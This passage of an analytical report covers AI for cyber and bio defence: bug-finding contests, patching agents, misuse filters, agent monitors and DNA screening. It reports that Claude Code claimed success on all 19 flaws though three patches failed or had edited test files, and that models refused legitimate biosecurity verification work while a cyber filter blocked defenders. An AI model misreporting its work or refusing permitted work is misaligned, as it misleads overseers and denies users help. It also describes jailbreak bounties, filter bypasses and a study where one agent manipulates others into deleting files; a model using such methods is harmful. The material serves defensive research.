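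All seven systems patched bugs in a similar loop. A language model proposed a patch, and ordinary software compiled the program and replayed the input that had caused the crash. Six systems also ran the project's own tests. If a check failed, the model received the error and tried again.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. Patches took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists found 83 more in follow-up work that ended in March 2026.

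These totals include every flaw that any team found, so a defender with only one of the systems would have done worse. For example, *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fourth-placed system found 28 flaws, including six real ones, and patched 14.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost per success, which could be a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on a bug report, or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched gives about $8,300 each. One defender would pay less than that, since seven teams often did the same work, but more than $152 to both find and fix a new flaw.

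### What the language models and agents added

Zhang and colleagues later ran plain fuzzing, with no language model, on the 63 planted flaws and found 34 under laboratory conditions. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs have to satisfy more complicated rules. The competing systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed, 15 of them in tasks that pointed to a recent change. Zhang and colleagues give most of the credit to the language models, because some of the teams that found these flaws had added little else to basic fuzzing.

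The contest is weaker evidence about how much freedom to give a model. Trail of Bits, a security company, used mid-priced language models inside fixed workflows and finished second with 219.4 points. Theori, another company, built the most agentic system and finished third with 210.7, but it would have beaten Trail of Bits without its larger penalty for inaccurate submissions. Both systems stopped scoring partway through, possibly because one version of Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points. Its system combined different methods, including eight different patching agents, but it also kept running. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the gap in scores.

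In one small part of the contest, which resembled a predictor's job, the systems received 13 reports from automatic code checkers and had to decide which described real flaws. Eight of them did, so answering "real" every time would have got eight right. Two teams that relied mainly on a language model's judgement got ten and nine right. Trail of Bits and the fourth-placed team relied mainly on whether their systems had triggered the flaw. All eight of their verdicts were correct, but they could not dismiss any of the false reports, because failing to trigger a flaw does not prove that it isn't there. Team Atlanta used the same approach but confirmed two false reports.

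Three systems patched flaws in the networking program Shadowsocks that they had never managed to trigger by running it. The same mistake occurred in five places in one large function, and the models recognised the pattern.

A more serious problem for defenders is that a patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two patching agents and had experts read the patches that passed. The experts rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval, a simple agent that Team Atlanta had used. Some rejected patches stopped an infinite loop by limiting the number of repetitions but did not remove the cause. One produced the wrong colours at the edges of an image, and another introduced a memory leak.

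The two highest-scoring teams did better, with 16% to 21% of their patches wrong. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several triggering inputs, fuzz the patched program, or have a model criticise the patch. Even so, if a defender had let either of the top two teams' systems install its own patches, about one in every five or six would have been faulty. A person who reviews patches before release can catch some of the faulty ones, and the delay matters less than it would during an attack, as long as attackers have not yet found the flaw.

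### The same model with and without feedback

A more direct way to measure the value of acting is to give one model the same task twice and change only what it may do. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. It used 60 branches, or points where a program takes one path or another, from 16 real C and C++ programs. An AI agent had to write an input that would make the program take a particular path. Reaching a chosen path is only part of finding a flaw, but flaws that fuzzers miss are often in code that runs only under unusual conditions.

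In one version, the agent could read the source code but could not test its inputs. In the other, it could also submit inputs to a checker, which ran the program and reported roughly how close each input came to succeeding. Seven models attempted every task in both versions, using Claude Code as the scaffold.

| Model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 55.0% |
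| GLM-5.2 | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3% | 35.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 8.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.3% |
| Mean | 19.3% | 36.4% |

Feedback nearly doubled the average success rate. To succeed, an agent first had to get the program to run the right function and then had to satisfy the exact condition for the branch. The success rate is therefore

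chance of reaching the function × chance of satisfying the condition once there.

The success rate was 0.626 × 0.308 ≈ 19% without feedback and 0.752 × 0.484 ≈ 36% with it. Improving only the first factor would have raised the rate to about 23%, and improving only the second would have raised it to about 30%. So feedback helped mostly by letting the agents correct inputs that were nearly right. Without it, some agents stopped at such an input because they couldn't tell it was wrong.

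The best model gained only five percentage points, or three tasks out of 60, and each model tried each task only once, so the difference could be chance. It still failed 27 tasks with feedback, so it had room to improve. It may be able to predict what a program will do from the code well enough that running the program adds little, though one model is not enough to establish this.

The scaffold mattered at least as much as the feedback. Qwen3.7-Max solved 30% of the tasks with feedback in Claude Code, but none in the Terminus 2 scaffold. More reasoning also helped. GLM-5.1 solved 18.3% without feedback at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 25.0% with feedback at its lowest. A defender who doesn't want to let a model run code can therefore recover some of the lost performance by having it reason more.

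*SWE-Test* compares two agents, one of which receives less information. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared an agent with a plain model on 300 of the 1,000 real flaws in *ChainVul*. They showed both systems the same relevant pieces of code, once before the flaw was fixed and once after. A system got a pair right if it reported the flaw in the old version and not in the new one.

Working as an agent raised this paired accuracy by 15.0 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a relatively weak model run without extended reasoning. It also raised the model's F1 score, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of reports that are correct, by 11.7 points. For the much stronger GPT-5.5, both measures fell by between 0.5 and 1.4 points. These falls are too small to mean much, because GPT-5.5 graded all the reports, including its own, and agreed with human experts only about three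 quarters of the time. But there is no sign that GPT-5.5 benefited from working as an agent once it had the right code.

Sun and colleagues used the published fix to help select the relevant code, but a defender looking for an unknown flaw has no such fix. They also tested agents that had to search the whole project themselves, and these did almost as well as agents that were shown only the relevant code. The searching agents had opened 95.6% of the key lines for flaws they found and 87.2% for flaws they missed, so they failed mostly because they did not understand code they had already read.

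*VulnRepairEval* (2025) found a much larger gap between a plain model and an agent. DeepSeek V3 missed the flaw in more than 80% of cases when researchers simply prompted it, but in only 26% when it worked as an agent. According to the paper, the agent did better because it studied small pieces of code in turn, while the plain model processed the whole codebase in a single pass. The agent also had no spending limit, so part of the improvement may come from extra computation.

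Together these results support the part of Gwern's argument about learning. An agent's biggest advantage is that it can choose what to read, which matters most when there is too much code to include in one question. Testing a guess and trying again helps weaker models a great deal and the strongest ones much less. Neither choosing what to read nor testing guesses requires write access to the software people are using.

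### Who chooses the next step in patching

Patching always requires a way to test the result, but the model doesn't have to control the process. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared four architectures in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, using 19 Java flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge. Every system received the source code, an input that triggers a crash, the change that introduced the flaw, and the project's tests.

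In the fixed workflow, ordinary code selected the relevant functions, prompted the model for a patch, tested it, and sent any errors back for another attempt. The single agent chose when to search, edit and test. The multi-agent system divided the work among specialised agents. The final system was Claude Code, which could also write and run its own scripts. The last column of the table gives the median number of tokens (words or parts of words) that each system processed per successful patch, calculated from Xu and colleagues' figures for 17 of the flaws.

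| System | Fixed with GPT-5 | Fixed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tokens per patch, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 37,000 |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 95,000 |
| Multi-agent system | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 | 111,000 |
| Claude Code | not tested | 16 of 19 | 179,000 |

With GPT-5, letting the model choose the steps made almost no difference. With Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code repaired six more flaws than the fixed workflow but used nearly five times as many tokens, while the multi-agent system did worse than the workflow. The numbers are small, and the systems differed in their tools as well as in how freely the model could choose the steps. Xu and colleagues think Claude Code did best because its general-purpose tools let it adapt to different kinds of flaw. Claude Code usually took about ten minutes, while the other systems often needed 20 to 30 even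 when they succeeded.

Both models are more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The comparison still shows how much of an agent's success a fixed workflow can reproduce. A company with thousands of known flaws to patch might sensibly try the cheap workflow first and give an agent only the flaws that the workflow fails to fix.

Claude Code reported success on all 19 flaws. When Xu and colleagues ran the full tests, they found that three of the patches either failed or had changed the test files. In one case the agent had stopped before trying its patch on every crashing input. An agent that can edit the tests can make a bad patch look good, whether or not its training encourages this.

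This is easy to prevent. The agent in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) can read the project through read-only tools and edit only a fresh copy. A separate program compiles the result, replays the original crash and runs the existing tests. The agent stops when a patch passes all three checks or after 150 turns. As with theorem provers, a simple program checks the work of a powerful but untrusted system. But tests are a much weaker check than a proof, as the patches rejected by Zhang and colleagues' experts show.

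Giving an AI defender better information can also help more than giving it more freedom to act. In *AgenticRepair* (2026), an agent repaired 150 of 200 real flaws when it was given an account of the program's structure, its behaviour while running, and the history of changes to it. The best of several ordinary agents, which used GPT-5.2, repaired 30 percentage points fewer. SWE-Agent, a widely used scaffold, repaired only 63 with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of these systems could act, so the ability to act does not explain the difference. Ordinary analysis software could supply much of the same information to a model that only answers questions.

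### Investigating an attack

Microsoft researchers tested how well read-only agents investigate attacks in ExCyTIn-Bench (2025). They simulated eight multi-stage attacks on a fictional company and collected the logs in 57 database tables. An agent answers 589 questions about the attacks by querying the database and using each result to decide what to look up next. It gets partial credit for finding some of the steps that lead to the answer.

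In the original tests, the models scored about 0.25 out of 1 on average, and the best scored about 0.37. Microsoft reported later in 2025 that GPT-5 had reached about 0.56. The rapid improvement suggests that the models had been limited by their skill at investigating rather than by their lack of power to change things.

The benchmark is easier than real investigation in at least one way, because every question concerns an attack that happened, whereas analysts spend much of the day on false alerts. It also doesn't measure how much an agent adds for an analyst who could ask an oracle the same questions one at a time. The agent would be faster, but whether it would be more accurate depends on how well the analyst chooses the questions.

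### Containing an intruder

The best-known tests of containment are the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests that defence researchers from five allied countries began in 2021. Entrants train software to defend a simulated network. In the second challenge, the network has 13 machines in three sections, and an intruder who already controls one machine tries to reach an important server. At each step, the defender can watch the network, examine a machine, remove malicious software, set up a decoy, or restore a machine from a clean copy.

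Restoring a machine is more thorough than removing the malicious software, but it interrupts the machine's users, so the defender loses points for doing it. The defender also loses points for every step that the intruder controls a machine, and many more if that machine is the server. The contest therefore tests the same trade-off as the threshold rule for blocking, except that the defender makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the next.

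The winning team, from Cardiff University, used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to train a separate defender against each of the challenge's two scripted attackers. The team also added a component to choose between the defenders. This suited the contest, but a real company cannot train against its attackers beforehand. Its network may also have thousands of machines and produce far more false alarms.

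The simulation also leaves out speed, the main reason for automating containment. Attacker and defender take turns, so the attacker waits however long the defender takes to decide, and a person who needed 45 minutes per decision would be at no disadvantage. The challenge can therefore measure how well a learned agent chooses between responses, but not whether its speed would save a network that would be lost while waiting for human approval.

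Recent tests of attackers suggest that speed and cost will matter a good deal. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up mistake had given them more initial access than it intended.

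The network had no active defenders to notice the intrusion, lock an account or disconnect a machine, so the result is evidence only about attackers. Either an agent or an analyst with a good predictor might have stopped the intrusion. But the models got through even though the institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary hardening, short of proofs like seL4's, will be enough without a person or system to respond.

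## Controlled tests of filters that block misuse

Most users of commercial models face the kind of safeguards that the UK AI Security Institute switched off for its test. Besides training the model to refuse, some developers use a classifier, a working non-agentic defence, as a guardrail. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has tested its own filters and has an interest in the results.

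### How the filter works

Anthropic published its first detailed account of such filters, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), in early 2025. The paper describes two classifiers placed around a language model. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it and, after every token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

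Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a user asks about the history of pesticides. The score stays near 0.02 for a few paragraphs, rises to 0.3 when the answer names a restricted chemical, and reaches 0.7 when it begins to explain how to purify it. The filter stops the answer there, so the user sees the history but not the rest of the explanation. The classifier has to score unfinished answers because chatbots display text as they generate it, and blocking a sentence doesn't help once the user has read it.

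A good classifier can fail because of a mistake in the code around it. During the first trials, one tester seemed to have beaten the classifier completely. Sharma and colleagues then found that their software had been sending users up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier flagged it.

### From written rules to training data

A classifier needs many examples of dangerous conversations, and real ones are rare. Sharma and colleagues made their own in four steps:

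1. People write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block advice on purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model with no training in refusal writes requests of both kinds, with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software produces variations by translating the examples, rewording them and applying known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
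4. Developers add ordinary harmless conversations and train a language model to tell harmful from harmless.

Developers can change what the filter blocks by editing the rules and retraining it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the filter caught almost every question about biology and sent it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, two months later, rewriting the rules and retraining the filter had reduced these diversions by about 85%. The rules are much easier to inspect than the goals of a trained agent, although the filter only approximates the rules.

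### The first trials

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. They were mainly concerned about an amateur trying to make a weapon, who would need reliable answers to many questions and could not tell which answers were wrong.

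The testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying. The testers submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The most successful tester got answers in full detail to six questions across all his reports.

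An attacker who gets full answers six times out of ten could still fail to build a weapon, because every step may need to work. If a process has ten steps, and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of a full answer on each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that partial protection can greatly reduce the danger. This kind of model probably overstates the filter's protection, because a trick that works on one step is likely to work on similar ones, and the attacker can look for the missing answers elsewhere.

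The prototype was also unusable as a product because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version, which covered chemical weapons, refused only an extra 0.38% of conversations and added 23.7% to computing costs. It cut the success rate of a set of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

That last result is weaker evidence than the human trial, because software assembled the attacks without adapting them to the new filter. People paid to break a filter will change their methods when one fails. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty programme for the first-generation classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

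### A cheaper successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had testers attack the older design again and then replaced much of it. One problem with the older design was that each classifier checked only part of the conversation. An answer that looks harmless on its own can look dangerous next to the request that produced it, so the new classifier evaluates both together.

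This raised computing costs by half. To bring them down, Cunningham and colleagues added a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, which costs almost nothing. It averages its score over several tokens, so that one odd word does not set it off. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. For those conversations, the code combines the two scores on the log-odds scale:

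final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7, which corresponds to a 33% probability of harm. A filter with a threshold of 50% would let the answer through, even though the probe's score suggested harm.

The probe and the classifier also make less similar mistakes than two ordinary classifiers do. This only partly solves Nagaraj and Lee's problem of identical monitors, because the probe and the classifier learned from the same kind of examples.

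The table compares four designs. A serious weakness is a method that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
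| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The newer design clearly costs less, but its gain in security is less certain because testers found so few weaknesses. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test questions and the bounties along the way.

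Nobody in the trial found a universal jailbreak for the final design. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Bypassing the filters can also make the model less useful. Two methods that worked against the older design reduced a model's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Other methods may reduce performance less, so defenders can't rely on this effect.

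### Filters against hacking

Fable 5's filter extends this work to cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing before release, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release, after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the filter and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everybody. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the researchers' method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

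Anthropic regards the bypass as minor because the work it allowed was routine for defenders. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a similar disagreement with a hacker who claimed to have broken the filter soon after the launch. Such disputes are hard to settle because developers set these filters to block many harmless requests too, so a request that gets past the filter may be harmless. Anthropic doesn't expect to stop every jailbreak, but it wants to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

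### Monitors for agents

When the guarded system is a team of agents, a monitor has to watch for harmful actions as well as harmful text. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) simulated five such teams, including one that booked travel and one that wrote software. In each run, they instructed one agent to manipulate the others into doing something harmful, such as deleting the user's files. This worked in 40% to 82% of cases, depending on the model.

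They then added a "guardian agent", which reads the messages between the agents and ends the session if it detects an agent acting maliciously. The last column below is an estimate, calculated by applying the reported reduction to the original success rate.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without a guardian | Relative reduction | Approximate success with a guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 82% | 55% | 37% |
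| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 27% | 55% |
| Mistral | 59% | 63% | 22% |
| Command-R | 49% | 30% | 34% |

The guardian did not noticeably reduce the quality of harmless work. In runs without a malicious agent, a language model rated the teams' plans at 3.67 out of 5 with the guardian and 3.56 without it. These ratings measure false alarms only indirectly, but a guardian that kept ending harmless sessions would presumably have lowered the score.

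These reductions are smaller than those for Constitutional Classifiers, though the tests are too different to compare directly. The guardian was an ordinary language model following a prompt. Sharma and colleagues found that trained classifiers did better than prompted ones, so training the guardian might well help.

Despite its name, the guardian is hardly an agent in any sense that matters for safety. It can only end the session, and it doesn't choose what to read. An engineer could replace it with a classifier that scores each message and a line of code that ends the session above a threshold, without affecting the other agents. It would be more agentic if it could question the agents, search their files or choose among several responses.

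Even the narrow power to end a session can do harm. If a team of agents is halfway through restoring a server after an attack, stopping them could leave the server unusable. A designer would have to decide in advance when the code may stop the work.

### A million events and ten attacks

Even with an excellent filter, most alarms will be false if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a filter detects 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If it checks a million events, of which ten are malicious, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and about ten correct ones.

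| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

The chance that a flagged event is malicious is therefore

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%.

If the system blocks automatically, it immediately stops nearly all of the ten attacks but also turns away about 1,000 innocent people. Under the threshold rule for blocking, this is worthwhile if a missed attack does more than about 101 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Help with a nerve agent easily meets that condition, but help with a clumsy phishing email may not.

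If the system only advises, it turns nobody away, but people have to review about 1,010 alerts. At ten minutes each, that takes 168 hours. A company that sees a million events a day would need 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and 99 of every 100 alerts they read would be false, so they might soon dismiss alerts without much thought. A chatbot's reviewers would also open the alert after the poisoner had his answer, when they could only close his account or warn somebody.

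So automatic blocking suits a chatbot better than advice does, provided that wrong refusals do little harm. Fable 5's developers reduced the harm from a wrong block, *B* in the threshold formula, by sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. If *B* falls to a tenth of its value, a threshold of 1% falls to about 0.1%. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filter to catch many requests that were probably harmless, and at launch it triggered in just under 5% of sessions.

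A second classifier can save a lot of reviewing. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, their probe would pass on about 55,000 of every million exchanges, far too many for people to read, and the filter would refuse about 500. Nobody knows how many requests are malicious, but if ten of the million were and the filter caught them all, 98% of its refusals would still be mistakes.

A developer can also look at several alarms together. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a harmless user who sends 20 requests has about a 2% chance of at least one false alarm, but only about a 0.02% chance of two or more if the errors are independent. An attacker who keeps trying will set off many alarms. Anthropic keeps records of Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

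But false alarms are not independent for a toxicologist or a security analyst. Many of their requests resemble attacks, so they will set off repeated false alarms, and counting those alarms will make them look even more suspicious.

### Refusing the defenders

Anthropic has published a list of what Fable 5's cyber filter should block. The list includes ransomware and other malware. It also includes penetration testing, in which a company pays people to break into its own network, and writing programs that exploit a flaw, both of which defenders do every day. It is often impossible to tell from a request whether its author has permission to attack the target, so the filter blocks this work for everyone. The filter should allow log analysis and incident response, though Anthropic warns that it will block some harmless requests of this kind too.

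Security staff have found this frustrating. SecurityBrief quotes one practitioner whose tests triggered the filter far more often than he expected from Anthropic's figure of about 5%. Even the term CVE, the standard label for a publicly known vulnerability, frequently triggered it. The 5% is the share of all sessions in which the filter triggers, but he took it for a false-positive rate. If 4% of sessions concern security and half of those trigger the filter, security staff lose half their sessions, yet this adds only two percentage points to the overall rate. In an emergency, such refusals can delay the response, as incident responders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found.

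Anthropic's main remedy is to check the user instead of the request. It offers Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but without the cyber filter, to organisations that it has vetted. A person decides once who may use the model, so access no longer depends on a filter's estimate of the user's intentions. This leaves out defenders who haven't been vetted, often including small organisations with few security staff. It also makes a vetted user's password more valuable to a thief, who could use it to reach the less restricted model.

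### What a filter cannot reach

A filter protects only the model it is applied to, so even one that did well in trials doesn't prevent misuse of open-weight models. Filters also cover only certain subjects. Fable 5's cyber filter, for example, doesn't cover fraud that involves no hacking, so developers need other safeguards against that kind of fraud.

After the Amazon bypass, Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, from a series of open-weight models made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the bypass did little harm. The same reasoning implies that blocking those particular requests gives little protection, since an attacker could have used another model.

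On Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, a jailbreak gets the lowest rating, zero, if it gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from other available tools. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been serious, but one that revealed it today would rate zero because every scanner can detect it.

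A filter therefore becomes less valuable as unfiltered models improve. A filter on the most capable model delays attackers until they can get similar help elsewhere, and during that delay vetted defenders can use the unfiltered version to find and patch flaws. Any flaws they don't patch will still be there when attackers can find them with an open-weight model.

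## Evidence from biological defence

Someone who gets past a chatbot's filter and learns about a toxin still needs materials, equipment and skill to make it. Defenders also depend on physical work, such as testing and making vaccines. In biology, researchers can therefore estimate fairly directly how much time an AI could save by acting.

### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists routinely order synthetic DNA from companies that build it to a sequence the customer sends. Many of these companies screen orders with software that compares each sequence with those of known toxins and dangerous pathogens and flags close matches. This software is a classifier, and the company has plenty of time to run it because an attacker gets nothing until the company decides to ship the order.

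A weakness of this method is that it relies on resemblance between sequences. Proteins with different sequences can have similar shapes and functions, and AI design tools can propose such variants. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *The Paraphrase Project*, published in *Science*, tested whether screening software would recognise them. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, they generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, entirely on computers.

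The screening software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. One tool caught only about 23% of them (Ticong, 2025, *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*). After most vendors had patched their software, average detection rose to 72% of all variants. The preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that average detection reached 97% for the variants that computer models rated more likely to still work. The 97% matters more for safety, because a variant that doesn't work is harmless. But that figure depends on the computer models correctly predicting which variants work, since nobody made the proteins.

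*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites later laboratory work on harmless stand-in proteins, which suggests that current design tools may not be good enough to make variants that both work and escape the patched software. Wittmann and colleagues also tested whether the software recognises a variant when a customer orders it in pieces. They cut 5,505 variants into about 700,000 fragments. Two of the four tools reliably recognised the variants from pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (DNA letters). Of the other two, one missed too many fragments and the other raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

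If future design tools can make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, comparing sequences will no longer be enough. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts what a protein does, starting with toxins. Wittmann and colleagues report that no such software is ready for use. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes Google DeepMind's proof of concept for watermarking AI-designed proteins. A watermark could help DNA companies recognise these proteins, but an attacker could use a design tool that doesn't add one. Both ideas would give DNA companies better information without giving an AI any new power to act.

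The bigger gap at present is that some companies do not screen at all. On 5 November 2026, the US government issued a policy that will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal funding for life sciences will have to buy from suppliers that verify their customers and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, these machines will have to refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with fixed code acting on a classifier's output.

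The US policy on synthetic DNA does not cover privately funded laboratories. 王 (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, that it also applies only to new machines, and that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many already in use. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. A more capable AI would do little to close the gaps in screening, because it cannot screen an order placed with a company that does not use it.

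### Checking the customer

Nearly every flagged DNA order comes from a legitimate researcher. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience said in 2025 that "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins. A company that refused every flagged order would mostly obstruct people working on vaccines and treatments, so someone has to check who each customer is.

Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, cite an estimate that checking the customer behind a flagged order costs £73, compared with £0.53 for screening the sequence. They tested whether language models could do the research more cheaply. The models checked where each customer worked, whether the email address belonged to that institution, whether the customer or institution was on a sanctions list, and whether the customer had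 published relevant work. They could search the web and, in some tests, four specialised databases. The models chose their own searches but could not approve an order, so they were read-only agents.

The table compares the best model with two human screeners on 41 customer profiles. Both screeners were among the paper's authors. The model's cost and time include a person's review of its report.

| | Human screeners | Gemini 2.5 Pro with databases |
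|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions about what to flag | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| Cost per customer | $14.04 | $1.18 |
| Time per customer | 15.6 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

With so few profiles, the difference in accuracy is not meaningful, but the cost saving is large. Access to the databases also helped, raising the same model's overall score, which includes source quality, from 83.7% to 89.8%.

Letting the model approve orders itself would save little more. The person's review takes 1.2 minutes and accounts for about $1.08 of the $1.18, so a company could save at most that much per customer by removing it. Acelas and colleagues recommend leaving the decision to people. In a small test of deception, they adapted a fake customer profile developed by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. The customer claimed to work for a company whose name and web address resembled a real company's, and eight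 of the ten combinations of model and tools accepted the profile as genuine. Acelas and colleagues did not report how human screeners would have done on this test.

Acelas and colleagues excluded several models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because they frequently refused the work on biosecurity grounds. Here, as with Fable 5's cyber filter, safeguards against misuse obstructed a defender.

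### Noticing an outbreak

Whether an attacker releases a pathogen or one emerges naturally, defenders need to notice it before it spreads widely. A test for a particular virus can't find one that nobody knows to look for. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a US monitoring project, is especially concerned about a "stealth" pathogen that spreads widely before people become seriously ill.

The project, now called SecureBio Detection, looks for such pathogens by metagenomic sequencing, reading the genetic material in a sample without choosing a target in advance. It belongs to CASPER, a network that monitors wastewater across the United States. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 samples the network collected from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. By March 2026, the public data had reached 1.3 trillion sequencing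 reads, each a short stretch of genetic code.

Software searches the reads for known pathogens and for signs of genetic engineering. When it flags a suspicious read, another program can try to reconstruct the surrounding genome. In a 2025 test, reconstruction worked very well on a flagged sequence that combined part of the Covid virus with laboratory DNA, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025). None of this requires an AI that can act on the world. A read-only agent might help investigate an alert, but public health officials would still have to decide whether to test people, warn hospitals or restrict travel.

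Faster analysis may also matter less than better samples. The published data average fewer than two samples per site per month, although sites may have joined at different times. An agent that finished the analysis in a minute instead of a day would save a day, but the next sample might be two weeks away. McLaren (2026) notes in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* that detection can depend less on who is sampled than on how much other microbes obscure the virus.

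The value of a more sensitive method is easy to calculate. If infections double every *d* days, a method that can detect an outbreak at 1/*k* of the size gives a warning earlier by

*d* × log₂ *k* days.

If infections double every four days, a method that is ten times as sensitive gives about 13 days' extra warning. Deeper sequencing or more direct sampling can improve sensitivity. SecureBio also collects hundreds of nasal swabs a week, and had four field workers doing this in late 2025.

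### Forecasting how a virus will change

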